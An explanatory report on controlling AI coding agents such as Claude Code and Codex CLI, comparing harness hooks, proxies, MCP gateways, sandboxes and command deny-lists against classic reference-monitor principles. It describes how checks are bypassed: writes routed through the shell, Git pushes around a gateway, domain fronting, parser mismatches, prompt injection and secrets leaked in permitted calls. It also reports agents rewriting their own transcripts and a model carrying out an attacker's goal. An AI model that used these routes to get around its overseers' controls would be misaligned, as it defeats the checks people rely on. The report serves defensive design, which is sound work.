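# Governing what AI coding agents do with the shell, files, Git, deployments and secrets

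## What can a coding agent do, and what would it mean to govern it?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by sending requests to a program that carries them out. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. A developer starts the agent in a folder of code and types what they want in ordinary language. The agent reads and changes files, runs commands and records its changes in Git, the system most software projects use to keep the history of their code. It can also start the jobs that release a new version to customers. Some of these steps need credentials, which are passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of identity.

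Most of this work goes through the terminal, the text window in which developers type commands. Developers already manage source control, run builds and deploy software there (Bui, 2026, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*), so an agent with a terminal could do all of this too. Governing such an agent means controlling which of these things it may do. One way is to put a proxy, a program that can log or refuse messages, between the agent and the services it calls. But a proxy governs only the traffic that passes through it, and much of a coding agent's work doesn't pass through a proxy.

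### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI turns that text into action. The program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The program runs the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message without a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

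The harness is the program around the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the word in the same way, for the layer that provides the tools and manages what the model reads. To change a file, the model outputs text requesting the change, and ordinary code in the harness makes it. Anything that reliably stops an action must therefore be in the harness or beyond it.

The tools can be very general. A shell is the program that runs typed commands, so Codex's shell tool can do nearly everything the developer could do by typing. It takes a command, a working directory and a time limit, and starts a new process on the developer's machine. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command its user could run, including build tools, Git and package managers. Users can add more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a harness to call tools on separate servers.

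### A running example

Suppose a developer maintains the code of a web shop, and an automated test has started to fail because the shop computes the wrong total when a customer enters a discount code. The developer asks an agent to fix the test and release the fix. A plausible run goes like this:

1. The agent runs the tests and reads the error.
2. It searches the project and reads the files that deal with discounts.
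3. It edits the faulty file.
4. It runs the tests again, and they pass.
5. It commits the change, which records it in the Git history on the developer's machine.
6. It pushes the commit, which copies it to the shared repository on a server.
7. A pipeline, the set of automated jobs that test, build and deploy code after a change reaches the repository, puts the new version on the production servers.

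The first four steps follow Anthropic's illustration of what Claude Code might do with the request "fix the failing tests". Up to that point, an error in the edit is easy to undo because Claude Code copies each file before editing it and can restore the copy. Anthropic notes that actions on remote systems, such as databases and deployments, have no such checkpoint, so the later steps are harder to undo.

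The agent also makes no tool call for step 7, so somebody watching it for a request to deploy would never see one. The arrival of a commit triggers the pipeline, which runs on a different machine, usually with its own credentials.

### One action at three levels

Step 4 appears at three levels. The first is the tool call, a short text request for the shell tool to run the tests. The harness receives this request before anything runs and can refuse it. The second level is processes. If the harness allows the call, the operating system starts the test runner, which may start other processes, such as a temporary database or a browser. The third level is system calls, the requests each process makes to the operating system to open a file, start a program or connect to a network address. One test run can make thousands of system calls.

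Checks at different levels have access to different information. The harness can relate a tool call to the conversation that led to it, but the words "run the tests" reveal little about what the test code will do. A check on system calls can identify exactly which file a process is trying to open, but not why. At that level, writing to a log file and overwriting somebody's work look much the same apart from the path.

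The levels also matter because an agent can produce the same effect by more than one route. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code's built-in file tools run inside the harness's own process, while shell commands run in child processes, and a control on one route to a user's files does not automatically cover the other. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in isolated containers. The study found that the access checks were inside individual tools, so a write that the file tool refused could still go through the shell. It used one model, in non-interactive mode, and each result applies to a particular product version. Similar gaps can exist beyond file tools. In January 2026 Bolin described Codex's sandbox, which limits what a process can reach, as covering only the shell tool that Codex itself provides,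 so tools from MCP servers had to supply their own guardrails.

### Whose authority the agent uses

An operating system grants a process permissions based largely on the user account it runs under. By default, a process that the harness starts on the developer's machine runs under the developer's account. It can open the developer's other projects and private files and use any credentials that the developer's own programs can use.

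*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses "principal" for the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and treats the principal as the unit of accountability. Li and colleagues observe that a coding agent has no principal of its own. The repository server that receives the push in step 6 therefore gets the developer's credentials and cannot independently determine whether the developer or the agent made the push. Claude Code adds an attribution line to commits, but a user can turn it off, and text in a commit message does not prove who made the commit.

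The title of Li and colleagues' paper compares this position to ring 0, the processor mode reserved for the core of an operating system. Taken literally, the comparison goes too far, because a developer's account often lacks administrator rights, and the paper acknowledges that approval prompts and sandboxes limit the agent's authority at its boundary. But these controls don't create a second, lower level of privilege inside the agent, so an instruction from the developer and a sentence from a downloaded file can both lead to actions with the same authority.

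Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege can be used to judge how much of that authority is unnecessary. The principle is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when investigating the misuse of a privilege. In the web shop, the fix needs access to one project folder and the ability to run its tests, and the release needs the right to push to one repository. Neither task needs access to the customer database or the developer's other projects.

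Nobody can write the list with confidence beforehand, because the agent chooses each step from the result of the last one. The discount bug may be in a library that the developer never thought to include. Saltzer and Schroeder considered changes of authorization during use a source of great complexity in protection systems, and an agent's work consists largely of such changes.

### Mistakes, injected instructions and hostile code

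Harm can start with the agent's own mistake. For example, the model might misread the error in step 1 and change the test so that it accepts the wrong total, or it might delete a folder that it wrongly identifies as temporary.

Anthropic's *How we approach security* defines prompt injection as an attempt to override or manipulate an assistant's instructions by inserting malicious text. The text might be anywhere the agent reads during its task, such as a bug report, a web page or a library's documentation. Li and colleagues identify prompt injection as a case of the confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program that holds one party's authority and lets another party steer it. In their account, the weakness arises because the model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the contents of files together and cannot tell them apart.

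Hostile code can do harm even if the model makes no mistake and nobody injects instructions into what it reads. The web shop's tests load packages that strangers wrote, and one of those packages may contain hidden hostile code. The model reads nothing suspicious and makes a tool call to run the tests. The harm then happens in the processes that the call starts and the system calls they make. This worry is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder list "confinement" among their basic terms, meaning that a borrowed program may use data while the system ensures that it cannot release the data.

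Which controls help depends on the source of the harm. Clearer instructions and a more capable model should reduce mistakes, but they are less dependable against injection because an adversary is also writing instructions. An instruction can also tell the model to inspect a package before running it, but once the package is running, its actions don't pass through the model. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, complained that the designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment and so built controls to contain accidents. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise do not count features that prevent mistakes as security. A confirmation prompt that catches a careless deletion is useful, but that is no evidence that it would catch an attack.

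### Deciding, enforcing and recording

Governing an agent requires a person or program to decide whether an action may go ahead, a mechanism to enforce that decision before the action takes effect, and a record of what happened. Saltzer and Schroeder picture the first two as a wall around each protected object, with a guard at the door. The guard decides whether to admit a visitor by comparing something he knows with something the visitor has. However good his decisions are, they protect the object only if the wall leaves no other way in.

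A person, a written rule or another model may decide whether a coding agent can take an action. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Interactive terminal sessions now start by default in auto mode, where, according to Anthropic, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. This changes who approves an action but does not by itself change what a process can access once it is approved.

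Saltzer and Schroeder doubt that a reliable record of a breach could replace prevention, because a clever attacker can erase the traces in a computer. Coding agents have this weakness because the harness writes the session transcript to files that the agent's own tools can modify. In Li and colleagues' experiments, two of the three agents rewrote their transcripts when run in a mode that bypasses permission checks. All three also accepted a forged entry as a genuine user message when they resumed a saved session. Such a transcript helps a developer diagnose ordinary failures, but an investigator would want a log that the agent could not write to, such as one on the repository server.

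### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

Saltzer and Schroeder hold enforcement to the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is difficult when a system receives the user's words and a stranger's in the same input. Saltzer and Schroeder are also suspicious of any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check. A setting that lets a developer approve a command once, so that the harness never asks again, is such a shortcut.

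Their principle of fail-safe defaults also applies. Access should be refused unless it is explicitly permitted. Users will soon complain if a list of permitted commands leaves out a harmless one, whereas a dangerous command missing from a list of forbidden ones may go unnoticed until it has done damage.

Anderson had described the kind of mechanism that could meet such a standard. His problem was a computer shared by users with different security clearances, any of whom might be malicious and able to write programs. The reference monitor, as he defines it, checks every reference that a program makes to data, to another program or to a device against a list of what that user may do. He sets three requirements for a mechanism that implements it:

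- It must be tamper proof, since otherwise its verdicts are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs run without it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson then applied the requirements to a commercial Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not meet the requirements for a monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000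 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times. A coding agent has a similar problem when a refused write succeeds through its shell, because the check works but another component can make the same change without it.

### Why a rule in the prompt is advice

Suppose the web shop's developer adds the rule "never push to the main branch without asking" to the project's instruction file. Claude Code loads this file at the start of each session, and the harness places the rule in the model's input along with everything else.

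The rule is not always invoked, because no step in the loop checks a proposed push against it. It only makes some of the model's outputs more likely and others less likely, and the processes that a tool call starts don't receive it. Nor is it tamper proof. It shares the input with error messages, web pages and other people's files, any of which may contain instructions to the contrary, and an agent with write access to the instruction file can change the rule itself. Its effect also depends on a large neural network, and no set of tests could show that the rule will hold for every input the model might receive.

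Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their audit of agent defences, finding that rules in the system prompt fail all three of Anderson's criteria. Methods that train a model to rank instructions by their source partly meet the criterion of being hard to bypass and fail the other two. The audit's conclusions rest on reasoning about design, not on measured failure rates. But one of their experiments shows that relying on the model can give uneven results. They planted a false date in a note to test decisions that depend on the date, such as whether a deployment freeze has ended. The note changed no decision in 30 runs, because a model that can run commands checks the clock. But when a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs.

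Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation. It states that the harness, not the model, enforces permission rules, and that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. For an action that must not happen whatever the model outputs, Anthropic directs users to a hook, a script that the harness runs before a tool call and that can block the call.

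Prompt instructions are still worth giving. A model that usually follows them will attempt fewer bad pushes, so the developer will have fewer to refuse. Bui makes prompt instructions the first of five safety layers in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. The other four are code outside the model. They restrict which tools the model can call, ask for approval, validate calls inside the tools and run hooks. Bui presents the layers as independent, so that if one fails, the others still work. That seems reasonable for a mistaken or injected tool call. A hostile package inside an approved test run is a harder case, because the four code layers act mainly at the tool call, before the package starts. Moving a check out of the prompt makes enforcement possible, but, as Li and colleagues conclude, the check is non-bypassable only for the path it covers.

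## What does a proxy see of a coding agent's work, and what does it miss?

A coding agent's harness exchanges messages with a model provider and may call tools on MCP servers. The commands the harness starts can connect to other machines. Everything else stays on the developer's machine, where the harness runs its own tools. A team can put a check at any of these points, and the check's position determines which messages it receives.

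### Between the harness and the model provider

A company can configure the harness to send its model requests through a proxy. Each prompt includes the output of earlier tool calls, so the proxy receives almost everything the model reads, including the contents of opened files and the output of commands. It also receives each tool call the model returns before the harness runs it. The proxy can block a prompt that contains customer records, for example, or hold back a response that contains a call to push to the main branch. A sandbox does not screen prompts and responses in this way, and Anthropic warns that isolating Claude Code does not change what goes to the model.

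Actions do not pass through this proxy. After it forwards a call to run the web shop's tests, the tests run on the developer's machine, and the proxy later receives only the text they printed. If a test deletes a folder without printing anything about it, the conversation contains no record of the deletion.

### At an MCP gateway

An MCP request names a tool and gives structured arguments, so a gateway between the harness and the MCP servers can apply rules to the operation. For example, the gateway can identify a request to close a particular issue, whereas a network filter may have only the issue tracker's address. The gateway can refuse the request, change its arguments or remove parts of the result before passing it to the model.

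Much of a coding agent's work never becomes an MCP request. Claude Code and Codex CLI have their own shell tools, and the harness runs those calls itself. Some MCP traffic can also miss a gateway. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes running a server either as a process on the developer's machine or as a remote service reached over HTTP. A shared gateway on the company network doesn't receive calls to a local server unless someone routes the harness's calls through the gateway. Once the gateway admits a call, the server can do whatever its code and credentials allow.

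### On the network

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a socket connected to a proxy server outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, this proxy restricts which domains a process can connect to and asks the user about new ones. Processes that a command starts inherit the same limits, so the proxy can stop a connection that did not appear in any tool call. For example, if a hostile package in the web shop's tests tries to contact its author's server, the proxy receives the server's name even though the harness received only a request to run the tests.

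How much more the proxy can read depends on whether it decrypts the traffic. Anthropic states that Claude Code's built-in proxy filters by the requested hostname and does not decrypt TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. The proxy can block a server, but it cannot distinguish downloads from uploads on a server it allows. Docker, whose sandboxes for agents use a similar filter, warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com gives agents access to all the content on it, including other users' content, and that agents could leak data through it. The web shop can't block github.com if it keeps its repository there, because the agent needs the domain to push the fix. In October 2025 Anthropic gave the same warning about Claude Code. It added that domain fronting, a technique that hides a connection's real destination behind a permitted hostname, may sometimes get past the filter.

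To decrypt traffic, a proxy has to present its own certificate, which the programs behind it have to trust. It can then read each request's method (such as GET for fetching or POST for sending), path and contents. Coder's *Agent Firewall*, for instance, accepts rules that allow POST requests only to named paths on one domain. Codex CLI has a limited mode for tasks that should only read from the network. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, an unofficial guide, that this mode blocks POST, PUT and DELETE requests even to permitted domains. The mode also turns off SOCKS5, a protocol for relaying many kinds of connection, because the proxy cannot look inside an encrypted tunnel to determine whether an operation only reads. Refusing traffic that the proxy can't read follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

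Even if it decrypts traffic, a network proxy receives nothing when the agent reads, edits or deletes a local file, or makes a local Git commit. Connections over other protocols can bypass an HTTP proxy unless the sandbox blocks them, as Docker's does with raw TCP and UDP.

### Inside the harness, before each tool call

The harness receives every tool call, whether the tool is its own or belongs to an MCP server, so a check here can cover calls that an MCP gateway misses and refuse them before they run. Claude Code's hooks run at this point.

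*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small harness built so that its parts could be varied one at a time. A guard works out where each file path leads and rejects any that lead outside the project folder. The harness also blocks changes to an existing file if the agent has not read it in the current session, or if the file has changed since the agent read it. A permission layer then allows the action, refuses it or asks the user.

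These checks work well for the file-editing tool, whose arguments include the path, the text to replace and the new text, so the harness can show the user the exact change before making it. The shell tool's arguments are a command, a time limit and a starting folder. The harness can check that the folder is inside the project, but no argument lists the files that the command will open. The checks also don't cover what the command's processes do once they start.

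The table below shows the web shop's discount fix at each of the four positions. In this example, the agent uses only built-in tools and pushes over HTTPS. The table omits the harness's own connection to the model provider.

| Step | Proxy before the model provider | MCP gateway | Network proxy | Check inside the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4. Run the tests | The proposed command, then the printed output | Nothing | Nothing, unless the tests open connections | The command, before it starts |
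| 2. Search and read files | The requested paths, then the contents | Nothing | Nothing | The paths and search terms |
| 3. Edit the faulty file | The proposed change | Nothing | Nothing | The path and the proposed change |
| 5. Commit | The proposed command, then the printed output | Nothing | Nothing | The command, before it starts |
| 6. Push | The proposed command, then the printed output | Nothing | The server's hostname; with decryption, also the path and contents | The command, before it starts |
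| 7. Pipeline deploys | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The MCP column would not be empty for a team whose agent opened a bug report through an MCP server, because the gateway would receive that call. No column has an entry for the deployment, because the agent never makes a call for it. A team can still prevent the deployment from any position that can stop the push, but only if the person writing the rule knows that a push leads to a release.

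### How much one shell command can contain

In the table, "run the tests" is a single entry for the harness, however many processes the tests start. A command can also join several programs together or run a script whose contents are in another file. The same command can do different things at different times. The agent runs the same tests in steps 1 and 4, but between those steps it edits some of the code they execute.

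Fan and colleagues' harness gives the model a description of the shell tool that lists its side effects as "anything the command does", with file creation, network calls, package installs and Git operations as examples. The harness does not track which files a command touched, and the description suggests checking Git afterwards. This helps with the project's own code, but Git reports only on its repository, so it would not show a changed file elsewhere in the developer's account. The harness also has a partial safeguard, which takes effect only after a file has changed. If a command changes a file that the agent had already read, the file tool refuses to edit that file until the agent reads it again.

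Performance gives teams a reason to rely more on the shell. Fan and colleagues compared an agent that had the full set of tools with one that did all its file and search work through shell commands. With Nemotron-3 550B, the largest model they tested, the shell-only version solved slightly more of the software repairs in the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark (69.4% against 65.8%) and cost less. The average number of tool calls per task fell from 98 to 67, while the median size of the largest edit rose from 18 lines to 54. Models that were weaker at using the shell did much worse without the other tools. Mistral Medium 3.5, for example, dropped from 68.6% to 45.4% on the same benchmark. When a model handles the shell well, the cheaper design therefore leaves fewer tool calls to check, and each check covers more work with less structured information.

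### The case for control at the proxy

The case for a proxy starts with the weaknesses of the alternatives. Son points out that many safety libraries run in the same process as the agent, with the same privileges. Hostile code in that process can skip the library or change its result without exploiting any bug. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, a position paper from IBM, Steinder and Franke (2026) argue more broadly that the platform must enforce restrictions because an agent may not follow those given in a prompt. They want a layer that intercepts and authorises every action, much as an operating system controls what its programs may do.

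Son calls MCP the right chokepoint for this because every tool invocation uses the same protocol method, whichever agent framework made it. One gateway can therefore apply the same policy to all of them. To put the gateway beyond the agent's reach, Son built it into the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system, in an experimental system called Anima OS. Agents run in a sandbox and can reach tools only through functions the kernel provides. If the model that classifies calls is unavailable, the gateway denies every call.

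The gateway combines fixed rules with that classifier. On 101 tool calls that Son wrote and labelled, it stopped 30 of the 37 dangerous ones and wrongly stopped 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the classifier, it stopped only 10 of the dangerous calls. The fixed rules and the log entry took about 11 microseconds per call and the classifier about 358 milliseconds, which limited the system to roughly 2.8 checked calls per second. One of the seven misses was a shell command that hid every file in a web server's folder. The call did pass through the gateway, but the classifier classified it as an ordinary renaming of files.

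*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence for a proxy. It starts from the premise that a credential usually grants more access than the job needs. An agent summarising one project's issues may hold a credential for many projects, and the server will accept requests for any of them. The paper's design, out-of-band policy enforcement, puts a boundary between the agent and the server. The boundary translates each call into an operation on a particular resource. It can then refuse the call, narrow it, hold it for approval or remove records and fields from the reply. The data owner limits what any agent may do, and each agent's own policy can only tighten that limit.

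The paper proves the last point under stated conditions. Let T(X) be the set of exchanges that a policy or credential X permits. If S is the owner's policy and P combines it with the agent's, then T(P) is a subset of T(S), so adding an agent policy can never widen access. The credential C imposes its own limit, so any exchange that takes place should lie in both T(C) and T(P).

The researchers then ran 3,621 trials with four models on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for managing work requests. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change took effect. With six written rules in the prompt, 57.6% of trials failed. Adding the boundary cut this to 0.2%. When each family of scenarios was given equal weight, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).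 With the boundary, agents finished 60.9% of the requested jobs, down from 79.1%, partly because the policy forbade some of them.

Timing explains much of the difference. In another test, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a second model reviewed the agent's answers but not its tool calls. The failure rate was 58.6%, close to the 61.9% with prompt rules only, because the reviewer acted after the data had reached the model and the changes had reached the server. A proxy between the agent and the model provider would have the same limitation if it filtered answers but let tool calls through.

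These results support using a proxy when an agent works with a business system through a known set of operations, as in the experiment. The researchers built the test cases themselves and based their prototype on Redpanda Data's production system, so an independent replication would be useful. The benchmark also focuses on cases where the policy should act, so its failure rates do not describe ordinary traffic. Even so, the effect is hard to dismiss because it was large and went in the same direction for all four models.

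### Does every relevant call cross the boundary?

Millstone and colleagues assume that every relevant call goes through the proxy and put paths around it out of scope. Without that assumption, the policy P no longer limits which exchanges can take place, because a call that bypasses the proxy can be any exchange in T(C), the set of all exchanges the credential permits.

Son's experience shows how difficult the assumption is to satisfy even in a system designed around a gateway, which an ordinary developer's laptop is not. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the gateway covered all 123 paths. The July 2026 revision withdraws that claim and reports a new count of 59 paths from agents to the system, of which the gateway covers 43. Ten of the others reach nothing that needs a decision. The remaining six can reach, without a check, resources such as stored data and messages.

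An agent with a shell can easily bypass a proxy. Suppose the web shop's team puts its repository server behind an MCP gateway and writes a rule that the agent may propose changes but never push to the main branch. The gateway enforces the rule on every MCP call, but the agent can also run Git in its shell with the developer's credential and push straight to the server. It can do this without any malicious instruction, because Git in the terminal is the usual way to push.

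The team could turn the shell itself into an MCP tool and disable the built-in one. Every shell call would then cross the gateway, but the gateway would receive the same short command that the harness receives now, with no field for the files and servers it will reach. Son's principle that every tool invocation crosses the protocol would hold, but most of the resulting file changes and connections would still go unchecked. This setup also wouldn't meet the conditions set by Millstone and colleagues, who require the translation of a call to expose everything a policy may need to inspect and any path it omits to be denied or governed separately.

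The assumption can still hold for a particular remote system. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, the server's credential stays behind the boundary. If the agent's processes hold no other credential for the repository server, the server will refuse a push from the shell. Blocking the direct network route adds a second barrier. Local files lack this protection because processes running under the developer's account can change them without contacting a server.

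### Sensitive content in a permitted call

Even a call that crosses the boundary can carry something the policy should have stopped. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) tested this with a benchmark of MCP-style runtimes, the programs that connect agents to tools. A script issued 18 attacks and 25 legitimate tasks in a fixed order, so the results measure the checks, not a model's willingness to attack. The attacks included using another caller's access, replaying an old approval and passing protected data to a forbidden destination.

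Liu compared two systems that enforce the same eight rules. Under these rules, for example, a tool's description cannot grant authority, a user's approval cannot replace a missing permission, and the check must apply to the resource that the call will actually reach. One system keeps its permissions, data and tasks in a single runtime. The other divides the checks between a gateway and a service. Liu also tested simpler configurations:

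| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Bare connection | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Common connection checks, with every prompt approved | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| The same checks, with high-risk prompts declined | 3 of 18 | 14 of 25 |
| Single runtime with all eight rules | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Gateway and service with all eight rules | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

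The identical results for the last two systems suggest that the rules matter more than where the software enforces them. The perfect scores are less informative than they look, because Liu built the attacks around the properties the rules protect. When Liu removed the check that matches a call to a permission, six attacks succeeded.

Tests with live models were less decisive. On 24 simulated office tasks, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol never tried to follow the planted instructions, although they reached it in 141 of 144 sessions. DeepSeek's model carried out the attacker's goal in four sessions without a controller. In sessions with a controller, the controllers blocked all ten calls it made towards such goals. Only three tasks differed in outcome, too few for a statistically significant result. The controllers also denied 40 calls unrelated to an attack, often because a date, title or channel name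 differed from the expected one.

The most relevant result for coding agents came from tests on real MCP servers. When an agent could read a secret and write to a certain file or web address, Liu's runtime and gateway both let it send the secret there as an ordinary argument, so they did no better than a direct connection. Their permission rules covered the caller, the tool and the destination, and all three were allowed.

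Two remedies helped. The first was to refuse further writes and transmissions after the agent had read something sensitive, which stopped the leak but also blocked the agent from sending an unrelated note. The second was to give the agent a handle, a reference it could pass between tools without reading the secret behind it. Handles stopped the leak without blocking unrelated work, but they did not help when the agent already knew the secret. Every configuration leaked a secret that was unlabeled or mislabeled.

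A coding agent will often know the secret because it reads files as plain text. If it reads a settings file containing the web shop's database password while looking for the bug, it could include the password in a later comment on the bug report. The gateway would receive a permitted call to a permitted tool. It could search the text for strings that look like passwords, but Millstone and colleagues claim only best effort for that kind of pattern matching. Liu does not claim to control all operating-system input and output, so the benchmark does not cover a password that leaves through the shell.

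### What the vendors leave outside their restrictions

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub's machines instead of the developer's laptop. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes a sandbox with restricted internet access, read-only access to the repository and limits on which branches the agent can push to. According to GitHub, the agent's firewall applies only to processes the agent starts through its Bash tool. By that description, the firewall does not cover processes started in other ways, such as an MCP server that the harness launches.

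The firewall always allows certain hosts that Copilot uses to work with GitHub, and by default it also allows a recommended list of hosts from which the agent can download packages. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, the page on which developers review a proposed change. The warning gives both the address and the command that tried to reach it, which a separate network proxy would have trouble linking. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that an organisation's administrators could turn the firewall on or off for all repositories, but each repository still has its own setting by default.

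Anthropic says that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts Bash commands, while the file tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the developer's machine. Because the sandbox doesn't limit the hook scripts that check tool calls, a team has to treat those scripts as trusted code and keep the agent from changing them. The Codex sandbox that Bolin described in January 2026 didn't cover MCP tools either.

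Adding an MCP gateway to Claude Code's built-in sandbox would cover MCP calls and shell commands, but not the built-in file tools, which checks inside the harness would have to control. Anthropic's alternative is to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container or virtual machine, which restricts the file tools, MCP servers and hooks as well. Anthropic warns that even then, an agent with network access can leak any data it can read, and an agent that can write to the project folder can change the code there.

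## Why is a shell command hard to judge before it runs?

A check inside the harness receives each shell command before it runs, but only as text. A command line is a small program. The shell interprets the text first, and then each program it names interprets its own arguments. To judge a command in advance, the check has to predict the result of both interpretations.

### From text to running program

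GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page in the Bash shell manual, lists the steps Bash takes to run a command. Bash first breaks the text into words and operators and parses them into commands. Before executing them, it expands patterns and variables and sets up redirections, which connect a program's input or output to a file.

Suppose the web shop has a folder called `orders` that contains `january.csv` and `february.csv`. The agent wants to count the lines in both files and save the result, so it runs `wc -l orders/*.csv > counts.txt`. The shell turns this text into something quite different:

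| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Split the text | The words `wc`, `-l`, `orders/*.csv` and `counts.txt`, and the operator `>` |
| Expand the pattern | `orders/*.csv` becomes `orders/february.csv` and `orders/january.csv` |
| Redirect the output | The shell opens `counts.txt`, erasing anything already in it, and removes `>` and `counts.txt` from the arguments |
| Execute | `wc` starts with the arguments `-l`, `orders/february.csv` and `orders/january.csv` |

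`wc` receives two filenames, but not the asterisk or the name of the output file. Those two filenames don't appear in the command's text because they depend on what is in the folder when the command runs. If somebody adds `march.csv` after the check but before the command runs, `wc` counts that file too. Although `wc` only counts, the whole command can destroy the old contents of `counts.txt`, because the shell empties that file before `wc` starts.

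The shell passes an option such as `-l` to the program without interpreting it. The option makes `wc` count lines, `ls` print a longer listing, and `grep` print only the names of matching files. A checker therefore needs each program's rules as well as the shell's. Many everyday programs have dozens of options, some of which write files or start other programs.

Claude Code's checker does part of this work. According to Anthropic, it splits a compound command into its parts and requires permission for each one. It checks the target of a redirection as if the agent had used the file tool on it, so it would detect `counts.txt` in the example. If a program has options that can write files, the checker prompts the user about any unquoted pattern, because a matching filename could look like an option. It also prompts the user when it can't fully parse a command or the command is longer than 10,000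 characters.

### Approving a test runner

For the discount fix, the agent first needs to run the tests. If the web shop uses JavaScript, the command is probably `npm test`, which Anthropic also uses to illustrate Claude Code's approval prompt. The prompt shows the command, the description "Run the test suite" and several options, including one to approve the command and not ask again. If the developer picks that option, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the repository.

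The text `npm test` contains none of the code that will run. The npm program looks up the test command in the project's settings, and that command loads the tests, the code they test and any packages they use. Build tools such as make also take their instructions from a file in the project. A saved rule that allows `npm test` therefore covers whatever code the project contains on the day of the run, including tests the agent hasn't written yet and later versions of the packages. An agent that is allowed to edit the project and run its tests can in effect run any code it can write.

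Asking the developer every time would not help much, because the prompt would always show the same two words. Rules about files don't solve the problem either. Claude Code applies a rule against reading a file to its own file tools and to the file commands it recognises in the shell but, according to Anthropic, not to a script that opens the file itself.

### Lists of allowed and forbidden commands

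Claude Code checks each command against its deny rules, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. An allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a deny rule.

A list of forbidden commands allows any command its author didn't think of. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) collected 1,709 such lists from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, and looked at seven basic file operations, such as reading, copying and deleting. If a list blocked at least one command that performs an operation, they assumed that its author wanted to block the operation. They had a language model propose other commands with the same effect and ran each one in a sandbox to confirm that it worked. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that blocked at least one command for it still allowed another.

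Adding the missing commands is difficult. A list would need 217 more entries on average to block every way of reading a file on the researchers' test system. Authors tended to miss less popular commands and commands with several uses. Chen and Lin suggest that authors leave off the second kind deliberately because developers need them for ordinary work. If so, some authors may not have wanted to block the operation completely, which slightly weakens the study's starting assumption. However, the model can't have found every alternative, so the true number of gaps is probably higher.

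Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and isn't "a security boundary around the program". Such rules still help against mistakes, because an agent that has misunderstood a task will probably use the usual form. Lecture slides from UT Austin likewise describe deny patterns as guardrails against accidents.

A list of allowed commands follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but every command that an entry matches has to be safe. A rule with no wildcard matches only one exact command, so developers who want fewer prompts use wildcards, which may also match options they have never heard of. Anthropic calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile".

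Commands on neither list go to the developer or to a second model. Chen and Lin cite a figure from Anthropic that users accept 93% of approval requests, and conclude that this middle category has become nearly as permissive as the allowed one. The figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may well be reasonable. Such a high acceptance rate still makes it risky to rely on the developer to notice the rare dangerous command that both lists missed.

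### Two readings of the same text

Better lists would not fix a structural fault that *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) describes in eight coding agents, including Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. In each of them, a checker parses the text of a command and applies its rules to the result. If the rules allow the command, the harness passes the original text to a shell, which parses it again. If the shell parses the text differently, the command can do something the checker did not approve.

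Li gave each test command to the vendor's unmodified checker and also ran it under Bash in an isolated container, where the test system recorded which processes started and which files changed. Li counted a violation only when the checker allowed a command and the run produced an effect that the policy prohibited. All eight agents' checkers allowed some commands whose effects broke the policy.

In some of these failures, the checker and Bash split the text into different commands. In others, the checker parsed the command correctly but didn't account for what a permitted program would do with its arguments. A better parser can fix only the first kind of failure.

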